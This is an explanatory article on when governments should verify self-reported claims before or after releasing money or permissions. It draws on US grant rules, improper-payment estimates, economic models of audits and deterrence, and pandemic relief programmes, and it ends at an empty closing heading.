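# Verifying self-reported claims before or after money and permissions are released

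## What does it mean to check a claim before or after acting on it?

Governments give out money and permissions largely based on what people and organisations tell them about themselves. For example, a charity states that it qualifies for a grant, or a manufacturer states that its product meets a safety standard. Verifying such a claim means comparing it with evidence that the claimant does not control. An official can do this before releasing the money or permission, or can release it first and check the claim afterwards. Governments have long faced this choice in public finance and regulation. They now also face it with companies that develop artificial intelligence, which report to them on how much computing power they use and whether they follow safety rules.

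### One grant, two routes

Suppose a small charity asks a US federal agency for $100,000 to train unemployed welders. On the form, it states that it is a non-profit, owes the government nothing, and will spend the money on training.

The agency can check the claim before it pays. A grants officer looks up the charity's legal status, asks the Treasury about debts and reads last year's accounts. Eight weeks later she approves the application and the agency pays. This is an *early check*, an independent verification that someone finishes before the agency releases the money or permission. An agency that opens an inquiry but pays before it ends has not protected the money. If the charity lied about its status, it gets nothing and the government has lost a few hours of an officer's time, but if it told the truth, the welders have waited eight weeks for no reason.

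The agency can instead pay first and audit later. It then relies on *self-attestation*, a claimant's own statement that it meets the conditions, which the agency accepts without independent evidence. The money arrives within days. A year later an auditor asks for the receipts. This is a *late check*, which means independent verification after the release. If the receipts show a car lease instead of welding lessons, the agency demands its money back, but the organisation may have nothing left to repay it with.

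Officials use the term *pay-and-chase* for paying first and trying to recover wrong payments afterwards. Recovery efforts often have disappointing results. They can cost more than the payment was worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026), so the law gives agencies some discretion over whether to pursue an overpayment.

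The auditor's one advantage over the grants officer is that she can see what the charity did. The officer could confirm the charity's legal status and debts, because those were already facts when it applied. However carefully she checked, she could not confirm how it would spend the money, because it had not spent any yet.

US federal grant rules lean towards paying first. Under the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an agency must pay most recipients in advance if they have, or show they are willing to maintain, adequate financial systems and written procedures for spending the money promptly. The advance must be limited to what the recipient immediately needs. While the grant runs, the agency may not withhold payment for allowable costs unless a law or regulation requires it, the recipient has broken the terms, or the recipient has an overdue debt to the government. Larger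 recipients then undergo a yearly organisation-wide audit, called the single audit.

The balance may be shifting toward checks before payment. COGR's *Points to Consider for Reimbursement of Expenses Under Active Grants*, a note from an association of research institutions, explains that an executive order of February 2025 tells agencies to build systems that record a short written justification for every payment. In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a rewrite of the grant regulations, which the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarises. Recipients might then have to explain why they are drawing funds as well as how they spent them, according to Ward & Berry's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grant Regulations*, a law firm's commentary. A written reason becomes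 an early check only if somebody tests it against evidence before the money is released.

### When, who, and what follows

People who argue about verification often fail to separate when a claim is checked, who checks it and how a false claim is punished. "Self-regulation", for example, can mean that nobody checks, that a firm's own auditor checks, or that a regulator checks later and punishes lightly.

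The checker may be the payer's own staff or an auditor whom the claimant hires and pays. Evidence may also come from someone who already holds the records, such as an employer, which is called third-party reporting. For Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, the Social Security Administration relies partly on wages that applicants report themselves and partly on tax data and a national directory of new hires, according to a Congressional Research Service report. The agency could consult the directory either before the first payment or a year into the benefit. For some facts, no such record exists. According to the same report, there is no known database of how much of the year a child lives with a particular parent, so a payer who wants to verify that has to send somebody to ask.

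How to respond to a false claim is a separate decision from when to check it. If an early check leads only to refusal, a dishonest applicant has little to lose by trying. A late check that leads only to repayment is arguably worse, because the applicant has had an interest-free loan and keeps the money if nobody audits him. Fines, bans from future programmes and prosecution give him more to lose under either timing.

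When a programme pays on self-attestation and loses heavily, as several US pandemic relief programmes did, the reason may be that it left checking until after payment. It may also be that nobody then checked the claims, or that nobody pursued what the checks found.

### From advance payment to lawsuit

Most large programmes combine several arrangements that fall between these extremes. The table begins with arrangements that set what a payer requires before releasing money, ordered from the least required to the most, and ends with those that operate after payment.

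| Arrangement | How it works | Early or late check |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payment on attestation | The payer sends money on the claimant's word, before the work starts | Late, if anyone checks at all |
| Payment against invoices | The claimant spends its own money and sends the bills; the payer pays unless something looks wrong | Mostly late |
| Prepayment review | The work is complete, and the payer examines the records behind the bill before paying it | Early for the money, late for the work |
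| Prior authorization | The payer must approve documents showing need if it is to pay for a service | Early |
| Payment in stages | The payer releases each instalment after examining the results of the previous one | Late for the last instalment, early for the next |
| Post-payment review | The payer goes back over particular payments and reclaims the wrong ones | Late |
| Periodic audit | An auditor examines a whole organisation on a fixed calendar | Late |
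| Lawsuit | The government or a private party sues over a false claim, sometimes years afterwards | Late |

Paying against invoices means the claimant has to finance the work first. A charity with no savings cannot train welders for three months and wait for reimbursement. The grant regulations in the eCFR let an agency advance cash for an initial period to a recipient that lacks working capital, then reimburse its actual spending. An agency that uses ordinary reimbursement has 30 days to pay unless it reasonably believes the request is improper, which leaves little time for a serious investigation.

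A payer can also move a claimant from one row of the table to another when it becomes suspicious. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, normally pays a very large number of bills without examining each one. When it finds a credible allegation of fraud, it can suspend payments to the provider while it investigates. "We don't want to let the money out the door while we're investigating," CMS official Bethany Messick said at a webinar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Messick*.

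### Permissions

Permissions work the same way as payments. When an applicant for a licence states that its premises are safe, the regulator can inspect them before or after issuing the licence. Most rows of the table have a counterpart for permissions. A limited or provisional licence is like payment in stages, and an inspection of premises already in use is like post-payment review.

Money and permissions differ in what the regulator can take back. If the charity repays its $100,000 with interest, the agency is roughly where it began. If a regulator withdraws its approval of a contaminated medicine, it prevents further sales but can't undo any harm to patients who have already taken it. The harm may also fall on people who had no part in the application, and a fine paid to the government is little comfort to them.

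This is a difference of degree. A city that licenses a food stall for a weekend risks little by inspecting it on the Saturday, and a grant to an organisation that has since dissolved is as hard to reverse as any permission. The right time to check depends on how much of the damage a later correction can undo.

### The two errors

Whoever decides on a claim can go wrong by releasing money or permission for a false one, or by refusing or delaying a true one. A *wrongful refusal* occurs when a true claim fails a check or the claimant abandons it because of the check, as when an honest applicant looks at the list of documents and gives up.

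Checking claims before paying can reduce the money paid out on false claims, but it can also deny or delay money to honest applicants. Suppose a hundred charities each ask for $100,000, and ten of them are lying. If the agency pays them all immediately, every honest charity gets its money, but $1 million goes out on false claims and the agency must try to recover it. If the agency checks first, it might catch eight of the ten liars but also turn away nine of the ninety honest applicants. Only $200,000 would then go out on false claims, but nine honest charities would be denied a total of $900,000, and the other 81 would wait for their money during the check.

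Which result is better depends on how much money the agency could have recovered, how much harm the delay causes, and what the refused charities would have done with the money. It also depends on whose losses one counts, since taxpayers lose money to false claims, while wrongful refusals hurt claimants and the people they would have served.

The trade-off arises because an early check must rely on the evidence available at the time and makes everyone wait, honest or not. A late check can use more evidence and delays nobody, but the money may be gone by then. Honest people can still be treated badly, for example if a claimant who did the work but lost the receipts has to repay the money.

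Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Comparing payees with government databases before payment is meant to do this. The Treasury says it extended this service from about 4 to 99 per cent of federal programmes in a year, in a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). A match is a reason to look further but does not prove that someone is ineligible.

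Both errors appear in a recent dispute over Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that US states run with federal money. In 2026 CMS held back federal funds from Minnesota three times. Most of the money was either for services that the state had earlier identified as high-risk and where CMS saw questionable variations in spending, or for providers that CMS regarded as high-risk or as billing abnormally. The first contested pause covered $243.8 million. In November CMS refused to pay $112.8 million and released the other $131.0 million, according to *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota*, a timeline from the health policy research organisation KFF. If CMS had paid at once, it would have had to try to recover the $112.8 million, but holding everything made Minnesota wait for $131.0 million that CMS then accepted it owed.

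Even this division is less clear than it looks. CMS reached it by examining 330 claims, of which 78 failed, and KFF attributes the refusal to documentation errors. A missing document doesn't show whether the care took place. The pause was also an early check for Washington but a late one for Minnesota, which had already spent the money.

### How much money is at stake

The best-known measure of wrong payments is the US government's estimate of *improper payments*, which are federal payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The estimate includes honest errors, so it is not a measure of fraud. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compiles agencies' estimates for their own programmes. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports a total of about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, across 64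 programmes at 15 agencies. About $153 billion of that was overpayments. The total since 2003 is about $3 trillion.

Those 64 programmes spent roughly $4.5 trillion, about three-quarters of federal spending other than interest, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*. So about 4 per cent of the money went out improperly. The rate varies widely between programmes. GAO lists 6.1 per cent for Medicaid, 32.7 per cent for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, and 68.9 per cent for a pandemic grant to theatres and other live venues.

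For an overpayment, the estimate counts the difference between what the agency paid and what it owed. Someone who was due $900 and received $1,000 adds $100 to the total. The $33 billion or so that was not overpayment, in GAO's breakdown, consists of:

- $14.3 billion in "unknown" payments, which agencies could not classify as proper or improper
- $10.0 billion in underpayments
- $8.4 billion in "technically improper" payments, where the right person got the right amount but the agency broke a procedural rule.

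The law requires agencies to include payments with missing or insufficient documents in their improper payment estimates, and these can make up most of a programme's total. The Department of Education reported an improper payment rate of 35.7 per cent for its main grants to school districts in fiscal year 2022, which officials attributed almost entirely to these unknown payments. A year later the department reported zero. According to GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026), its inspector general found the new estimate unreliable because of problems with the sampling and the method. Neither rate is a good guide to how much the districts misspent.

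CMS likewise states that its reporting is not designed to measure fraud. Its newest estimate of improper payments in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, is $33.96 billion for fiscal year 2026, or 7.32 per cent of payments. The estimate is based on claims from July 2024 to June 2025, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026), so the claims were more than a year old when it came out.

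The government-wide total omits Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash welfare programme that spent about $16.5 billion in 2025, and inspectors general regard some of the estimates it does include as unreliable. Missing estimates also make changes from year to year hard to interpret. GAO explains that the total rose by $24 billion in 2025 largely because some programmes reported an estimate that they had not reported the year before. CRFB points out that the total also excludes most of the gap between the taxes people owe and those they pay on time, which the tax service put at roughly $600 billion for 2022. This omission matters here because tax returns are self-reported claims.

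The improper payment rate also mostly leaves out wrongful refusals. Underpayments capture some of the harm to people who were paid too little, but an applicant who gave up halfway through the form received no payment to sample. Yet agencies answer to Congress for this rate. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, an agency fails to comply if any programme's estimated rate reaches 10 per cent, and the compliance criteria that GAO lists include no limit on wrongful refusals. An agency that wants to comply therefore has a reason to add early checks even where the harm to honest claimants outweighs the money saved.

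## What does economic theory say about when to check first?

Whether a payer needs to check claims before paying depends largely on how well the threat of a later audit deters false claims by itself. Economists study that threat by comparing what a dishonest claimant could gain with what he could lose.

### When the threat of an audit is enough

Suppose a false claim would gain the claimant an amount *g*. The payer pays immediately and audits later with probability *a*. If the audit exposes the lie, the claimant repays a fraction *r* of the gain and pays a fine *F*. Both count only what the payer can actually collect, which may be much less than the claimant legally owes. If he cares only about money, and about the average result rather than the risk, he gains nothing by lying when:

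*a*(*r*·*g* + *F*) ≥ *g*

Deterrence means that people refrain from making false claims because they expect the payer to catch and penalise them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, apply the same reasoning to harmful acts in general. In their model, a person commits the act if the benefit is at least as large as the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The sanction has a ceiling, which they interpret as the person's wealth.

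A solvent firm that lies to get a $10,000 payment must, if caught, return the money and pay a $20,000 fine. If the payer audits one claim in three, the firm's expected penalty is $10,000, which cancels the gain. Any higher audit rate makes lying unprofitable on average. But if the claimant has spent the money and the payer can collect only $5,000, the claimant comes out $5,000 ahead even if the payer audits every claim. Auditing more claims would recover more money, but it could not make lying unprofitable. No audit rate is high enough whenever the amount the payer can collect, *r*·*g* + *F*, is less than the payment, *g*, because the audit rate, *a*, cannot exceed one.

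*Limited liability* is the limit on what a payer can recover from a wrongdoer. The claimant's assets or the law may set this limit. If a statute allows the payer to demand only repayment, then *r* is one and *F* is zero, and even a rich firm loses nothing on average by lying unless the payer audits everybody.

Within that limit, high fines are a cheap substitute for audits. If the firm owed $100,000 when caught, auditing one claim in ten would deter it as well as auditing one in three does at $30,000. Kaplow and Shavell credit this argument to the economist Gary Becker, who made it in 1968. In an economics dictionary entry, *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) gives the equivalent rule for damages. If a wrongdoer has to pay only some of the time, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that he pays. The rule fails when that amount exceeds what he owns, which lawyers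 call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell lists several responses, including criminal liability, minimum asset requirements and making a third party with some control over the wrongdoer also liable.

A payer could use the last of these by requiring a guarantor. The guarantor would then have a good reason to investigate the applicant before signing, so someone other than the payer would do the early check. This has the same drawback, since an honest applicant with no assets may be unable to find a guarantor.

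Claimants who are owed something are easier to deter, because the payer can take that away too. Suppose a man entitled to $6,000 claims $10,000, and would forfeit all of it if caught. Lying gains him $4,000 if he is not caught and loses him $6,000 if he is, so auditing 40 per cent of such claims is enough to deter him. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. She must never mark an honest student below his true score, and honesty must be each student's best policy whatever the others do. If the worst punishment is a zero, and some students deserve a zero, she cannot give everyone the right grade on average without retesting the whole class, because students who deserve a zero lose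 nothing if they are caught lying.

In their example using US income tax brackets, by contrast, nobody deserves the equivalent of a zero, and auditing 30 per cent of taxpayers is enough. But this result assumes that the government takes a cheat's entire income, a penalty few legislatures would approve.

None of this applies well to honest mistakes. The threat of a fine may make people fill in forms more carefully, but someone who doesn't know his claim is wrong is not weighing the chance of being caught. Even a perfect deterrent would not eliminate improper payments, because they include such mistakes.

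### Comparing the costs

If late checks leave some false claims undeterred, the payer still has to ask whether checking early would cost more than it saves. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *s*, the share of claims that are false
- *L*, the net loss on each false claim if the payer pays first, after any recovery
- *c*, the cost of an early check
- *d*, the cost of the delay to an honest claimant
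- *e*, the share of honest claimants whom the check wrongly refuses
- *v*, the value lost when that happens.

Every early check costs *c*, and each honest claimant also bears the delay and the risk of wrongful refusal. Paying first costs *L* on each false claim. The payer should therefore check first if:

*c* + (1 − *s*)(*d* + *e*·*v*) < *s*·*L*

Suppose the check costs $50, delay costs an honest claimant $20, the check wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest claimants at a loss of $3,000 each, and each false claim that is paid costs $8,000. The expected cost of wrongful refusal is $30 per honest claimant. If 2 per cent of claims are false, checking first costs $99 per claim and paying first costs $160. If only 1 per cent are false, checking first still costs about $100, but paying first costs $80. The two costs are equal when about 1.24 per cent of claims are false, or roughly one in 80.

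The result is also sensitive to the other figures. The table keeps the share of false claims at 2 per cent and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per claim of checking first | Cost per claim of paying first | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $99 | $160 | Check first |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 1% to 4% | $187 | $160 | Pay first |
| Delay costs an honest claimant $100 instead of $20 | $177 | $160 | Pay first |
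| Later recoveries halve the net loss to $4,000 | $99 | $80 | Pay first |

An agency that considered only its own budget would check first in every row, because a check costs $50 and the expected loss per claim is $160, or $80 in the last row. It would be wrong in all three changed cases because it would be ignoring what honest claimants lose.

For some permissions the loss is much larger. If a false claim caused $8 million of harm, the same early check would be worthwhile even if only one claim in 80,000 were false. Real safety checks cost far more than $50, but a large enough irreversible harm can justify an expensive check even when nearly all applicants are honest.

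The formula assumes that the check catches every false claim. If it catches only eight in ten, the break-even share in the example rises from 1.24 to about 1.55 per cent. The formula also treats *L* as a constant, but *L* includes the cost of late audits, and auditors spend much of their time on honest claims. The audit cost per false claim therefore rises as false claims become rarer. If the payer audits one claim in twenty at $500 per audit, audits cost $25 for every claim paid, which is $1,250 per false claim when 2 per cent of claims are false and $2,500 when 1 per cent are.

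The most dangerous assumption is that *s* is fixed, because people respond to how the payer checks. A programme that pays first may start with 1 per cent of claims being false and be right not to check. If word then spreads that auditors can't recover money once people have spent it, the share might rise to 5 per cent, and the payer would lose $400 per claim to avoid a check costing about $98.

An agency can make the same mistake in reverse. Once it checks every claim, liars may stop applying, and its officers will then find so few false claims that the checks might look like a waste of money. In the comparison, *s* should be the share of claims that would be false if the agency paid first, which an agency that has always checked cannot observe. Medicare has used prior approval, later audits and lawsuits, and it offers some evidence on how claimants respond to each.

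### Liability and safety regulation

The economic literature on timing grew partly out of a question about accidents. A government can let people take risks and make them pay for any harm, or it can impose safety rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which is better:

- Differences in knowledge. A factory may understand its own process better than any inspector does, in which case making it liable lets it choose sensible precautions. Sometimes the authority knows more.
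- Whether the party could pay for the harm. A small firm that could cause a large explosion has little reason to worry about the part of the damages that it could never pay.
- Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to go to court.
- Administrative costs. Courts have nothing to do until harm occurs, whereas regulators have to spend money on firms that would never have hurt anybody.

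The parallel with checking claims is close but not exact. Liability needs a victim who sues, while an auditor can find a false claim that nobody has noticed. A regulator can also enforce a safety rule with a late check, by inspecting a factory after it opens. Still, the middle two determinants correspond to parts of the deterrence condition. Inability to pay reduces the penalty the payer can collect, and escaping suit has the same effect as a low audit rate. A government can make up for a low chance of suit by raising damages, but higher damages have no effect on someone who is already unable to pay.

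The cost advantage of liability may also be smaller than it seems. Liability costs nothing until somebody is harmed, but Shavell's 2008 entry cites estimates that the system then spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Pay-and-chase has a similar problem, because pursuing a payment can cost more than the payment itself.

In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) suggested that societies mostly get this choice right, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. This is a broad judgement about how existing practice fits the four determinants, and it does not measure how well any particular rule works.

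Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither regulation before harm nor liability after it is necessarily better, and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulators lack perfect information, so their rules will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability deters too little when firms might escape suit or be unable to pay. A payer can apply the same logic by checking a few basic facts about everyone early, such as legal status and debts, and leaving the rest to audits backed by fines. The early check removes claimants who would never be worth suing, so those who remain have something to lose and fines can deter them.

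### Competing for one award

So far we have considered each claim separately, but grants and licences are often scarce, and applicants compete for them by describing how good they are. If the awarding body believes the best description without checking, every applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a payer who has one grant to award and can check applicants' claims first. Each applicant privately knows how valuable its project would be to the payer. Checking costs money but reveals the truth perfectly, and the payer cannot charge or fine applicants. The paper shows that the payer does best by choosing a favoured applicant and a threshold. The payer calculates each applicant's net claim by subtracting the cost of checking that applicant from the value the applicant claims. If every other applicant's net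 claim is below the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant unchecked. Otherwise, the payer checks the applicant with the highest net claim and awards it the grant if the claim is true.

Say a check costs $10,000, the threshold is $50,000 and group A is the favoured applicant. If group B claims a value of $45,000 and group C claims $55,000, their claims net of the checking cost are $35,000 and $45,000. Both are below the threshold, so A gets the grant without a check. If C instead claims $80,000 and A claims $70,000, the payer checks C. Exaggerating doesn't help B or C, because neither can win without passing a check. It doesn't help A either, because whether A gets the grant unchecked doesn't depend on its own claim.

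The payer saves money by not checking anyone when no applicant other than the favoured one looks promising enough to justify the expense. Less intuitively, an applicant is more likely to be the favoured one if checking them is expensive. An agency that followed this advice would have trouble explaining it to the losing applicants.

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses a payer who learns the truth only after making the award. The payer can then punish a winner who lied, but only by destroying part of the benefit he has received. In one of the paper's real examples, a supplier to a US-funded aid programme in Syria tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets and made about $106,000 from it. The US aid agency banned him from future work, but he had already supplied the baskets.

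With such a limited penalty, giving the award to the highest claim turns into a lottery. A weak applicant who tells the truth has almost no chance, so he does better by claiming the maximum and accepting that he may lose part of the prize later. Once weak applicants do this, middling ones have to follow, and then strong ones. Everyone ends up making the same claim, so the claims don't help the payer tell strong applicants from weak ones.

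To prevent this, the payer has to give weak applicants a real chance of winning, so that they have a reason to be honest. If the payer can destroy 40 per cent of a liar's prize, an honest weak applicant needs at least 60 per cent of the strongest applicant's chance of winning. When there are many applicants, the best procedure is to ask each whether it is above a certain standard, shortlist all those who say yes and some of those who say no, and pick a winner at random from the shortlist. With a 40 per cent penalty, the payer would shortlist roughly 60 per cent of those who say no. When there are few applicants, the payer should choose the one with the highest claim, but set a minimum and a maximum on what anyone can claim.

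To keep applicants honest this way, the payer knowingly gives some awards to weaker applicants, and beyond a certain number of applicants, attracting more does not improve the result. A larger penalty would reduce the problem, which would disappear if the payer could always take back the entire prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that with full and certain recovery, plus a cost of verification, their model becomes equivalent to that of Ben-Porath and colleagues. So checking late is worse here only because a winner can keep part of what he got by lying.

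### An auditor who expects honesty has no reason to audit

All the reasoning so far assumes that the payer will carry out the checks it has announced, but it may have a reason not to. If the threat of an audit deters every false claim, auditing is a waste of money. If the payer therefore stops auditing, claimants no longer have a reason to stay honest. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the payer would benefit from being able to bind itself to audits it will later want to skip.

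Suppose an audit costs $500. If the payer can collect $30,000 from a liar, auditing pays for itself when at least one claim in 60 is false. If it can collect only $5,000, at least one in ten must be false. Limited liability therefore weakens late checks, because the claimant has less to lose by lying and the payer has less reason to audit.

Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, compares monitoring, in which an employer checks on a worker during the work, with auditing, in which the employer sees whether the project succeeded before deciding whether to investigate. For example, an employer can watch a workplace camera live or record the footage and review it later. Strausz defines timing relative to the outcome of the work, not to payment. In his model, what the worker gets depends on the result of any check, so both procedures could come before the money is released.

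If the employer could commit to a plan in advance, auditing would never be worse than checking before the outcome is known, because she could ignore the outcome. If she can't commit, knowing the outcome can hurt her. Suppose the work costs a contractor $400 in effort and adds $2,000 to the project's expected value. If he shirks, the project still succeeds half the time. A check costs the employer $50, and the worst she can do to a shirker is refuse to pay him.

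Under monitoring, she can offer $400 and watch every time. The contractor will still shirk one time in eight, because if he shirked less often, she would save too little in pay to cover the cost of watching. She spends an average of $400 on pay and checks and loses another $250 of value to shirking, for a total of $650.

Under auditing, she sees the result first. After a success, the chance that he shirked is only one in fifteen. An audit would save her about $27 on average but cost $50, so she doesn't audit successes. She will audit failures, but a shirker fails only half the time, so she has to offer $800 to make him work. He then always works, and she never needs to audit. This arrangement costs her $150 more than monitoring.

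Whether auditing or monitoring is better depends on the value of the work and how much the employer can pay. If the work added $20,000 of value, occasional shirking would be very costly, so auditing would be better. But if the employer couldn't afford to offer $800, auditing only the failures would no longer be enough to keep the worker from shirking, and Strausz finds monitoring is then strictly better.

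How far this applies to false claims is unclear. Strausz studies hidden effort and says it is an open question whether his results extend to hidden facts, such as an applicant's income or legal status. In his model, failure proves that the contractor shirked, which is rarely true of a training course or a research project. The effect of good news is most likely to carry over. An auditor who has read a glowing final report has less reason to ask for the receipts, even though a dishonest claimant could have written it.

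A law that requires audits can help, because it takes the decision whether to audit away from the auditor. The single audit requirement does this for large recipients of US grants. It's easier to bind an agency to audit everybody above a certain size than to audit a random 10 per cent because, as Strausz notes, outsiders have difficulty verifying that someone followed a random procedure. However, an auditor can meet a legal duty to audit and still do the audit poorly.

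### Rewarding people who confess

An agency can also get information from the wrongdoers themselves. Kaplow and Shavell study self-reporting, in which people admit to having broken a rule. This differs from self-attestation, in which people state that they have complied.

They propose charging those who confess a fixed penalty equal to the average penalty they would face by keeping quiet. The solvent firm in the earlier example faces a one-in-three chance of paying $30,000, so the agency would let it settle for $10,000, or slightly less, if it comes forward. Firms that have lied then have no reason to hide it, and the offer doesn't encourage more lying because a firm still expects to pay the same amount.

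The agency does not have to audit firms that confess. Confessing also reduces a firm's risk, since it pays a known amount instead of possibly facing a large fine. But where few firms cheat, the agency saves little. If 20 of 1,000 firms have made false claims and all of them confess, an agency that audits a third of the rest will carry out about seven fewer audits.

The discount for confessing also works only if the expected penalty for staying silent is large enough. A claimant who can pay only $5,000 and faces a one-in-three chance of an audit would pay no more than about $1,667, his expected penalty, to settle. He could make a $10,000 false claim, confess the next day and keep most of the money. Leniency for confession cannot replace checking such a claimant before releasing the money.

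### Random or scheduled inspections

An agency that inspects repeatedly also has to decide how predictable to be. A restaurant that knows the inspector comes every March can scrub the kitchen in February and neglect it in April. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines when a regulator should accept this risk. In the model, a firm's quality changes over time, partly because of its own effort, and the firm profits from a reputation for quality. Inspections are costly and reveal the firm's current quality to the public.

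For a given budget, random inspections give firms the strongest incentives to maintain quality, because a visit is equally likely at every moment. But they are a poor way to gather information, since the inspector may return a week after the last visit, when little can have changed. Scheduled reviews are better if the regulator mainly needs information and firms have their own reasons to maintain quality. One example is aircraft maintenance, where US rules require some checks after a set number of flight hours.

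When both purposes matter, the best policy combines them. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. It then inspects some of the firms whose period has ended and moves the others into a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random, regardless of how long each has been there. This result depends on the regulator keeping to its announced policy. The model also relies on reputation rather than fines, so it fits a public hygiene rating better than a confidential grant audit.

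A tight budget can reverse the advice about incentives. According to Varas and colleagues, the economist Edward Lazear concluded in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. The deterrence condition suggests why. Suppose an agency pays 900 firms $10,000 each, can collect $30,000 from any firm it catches lying, and has money for 90 audits. If it chooses at random from all 900, each firm faces a one-in-ten chance of an audit, which deters none of them. If it announces that it will audit only the 270 firms in one region, each of those faces a one-in-three chance, which is just enough to deter them. The other 630 can then lie without risking an audit, but random audits of all 900 would not have deterred them either.

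## What happened when pandemic programmes paid on self-attestation?

In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law for people and businesses hit by COVID-19. Three of the programmes it created or expanded paid out more than a trillion dollars in total, largely on self-attestation.

### What applicants stated and what anyone checked

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which states ran with federal money, paid weekly benefits to self-employed workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Under ordinary insurance, state staff review each application and can ask the former employer to confirm it, but a self-employed person has no employer to ask. For the first nine months, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, applicants certified their own work history and their reason for being out of work, and the state then approved the claim and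 paid. Each week, they certified that they were still eligible. States could backdate a claim, so the first payment might cover many weeks.

The Paycheck Protection Program lent to small firms and non-profits through banks and other private lenders. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, fully guaranteed the loans. Borrowers certified that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary. Those that spent at least 60 per cent of the loan on payroll and the rest on other permitted costs could apply to have it forgiven, and the SBA would repay the lender.

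Lenders had to obtain evidence of the borrower's employees and confirm its average payroll, but they did not assess whether it could repay. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2024) reports that before lenders paid, the SBA checked only for duplicate applications in the first round, from April to August 2020, and ran an automated eligibility screen in the second, from January 2021. Lenders had little reason to be strict, since they initially earned a 5 per cent fee on loans of up to $350,000 and the guarantee covered their losses if they had followed the programme's rules.

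The SBA made the Economic Injury Disaster Loans itself. Applicants certified, among other things, that their business existed by 31 January 2020 and was small enough to qualify. A contractor's software screened the applications and tried to verify bank accounts, but the contractor estimated that 40 per cent of banks collected too little information to allow this. Until August 2020, SBA team leaders approved applications in batches, with little or no further review, if the software had not raised certain fraud alerts. The agency approved about 3.2 million applications between April and August. It could not compare them with tax records because the CARES Act restricted its use of applicants' tax information. Congress removed that restriction in December 2020, and the SBA began using tax data the following April.

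The programmes relied on different safeguards after payment. States were supposed to compare unemployment claims with employment and income records after paying. The disaster loans were not forgivable, so the SBA expected to recover any overpayment when borrowers repaid. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the SBA could examine a loan before forgiving it. This could catch a real business that had borrowed too much, but a thief could avoid this review by never applying for forgiveness. The SBA's inspector general, its independent internal watchdog, warned that a large number of borrowers who did not apply could be a strong sign of fraud.

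By July 2024 the SBA had forgiven about $760 billion and refused applications worth about $2.6 billion. Its staff had manually reviewed 3.7 per cent of the loans.

### How much was improper, and how much was fraud?

The Department of Labor estimated that 35.9 per cent of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payments were improper. For fiscal year 2023, the SBA estimated that 40.5 per cent of Paycheck Protection forgiveness payments were improper, as were 49.2 per cent of guarantee purchases, which are payments to lenders whose borrowers have defaulted.

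These rates measure improper payments, not fraud, and a programme that asks for few documents is likely to have many payments that count as improper only because documents are missing. Guarantee purchases also involve only loans that went bad, so their rate is a poor guide to the typical borrower. The SBA's outside auditor questioned how the agency reviewed its samples and whether it drew them from a complete pool of loans. As head of GAO, Dodaro (2023) told Congress in *Emergency Relief Funds* that most relief money went to the intended recipients in the intended amounts.

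GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) estimates that unemployment insurance fraud likely totalled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023. All unemployment programmes together spent about $900 billion, so the estimated fraud was roughly 11 to 15 per cent of spending. GAO found a higher fraud rate in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the other programmes. By April 2024, states had formally identified only $4.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments in the pandemic programmes. The rest of GAO's estimate is inferred fraud that no state has tied to a named claimant.

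The SBA's inspector general estimated in June 2023 that the agency had paid out $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans and grants, $64 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and $136 billion through the disaster loan programme. The SBA's managers argued that the inspector general's method greatly overstated fraud, and put likely fraud at about $36 billion. Part of the gap comes from how fraud was defined, since a loan can show warning signs of fraud and still be legitimate. But a gap of more than $160 billion also shows how little anyone knew about who had received the money.

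The inspector general estimated that about 8 per cent of Paycheck Protection lending was potentially fraudulent, compared with roughly a third of the disaster loan money. One possible reason is that private lenders had to see payroll records, whereas disaster loan applicants mostly had to pass automated checks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programmes attracted different applicants and warning signs may have been easier to spot in one than in the other.

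### How much came back?

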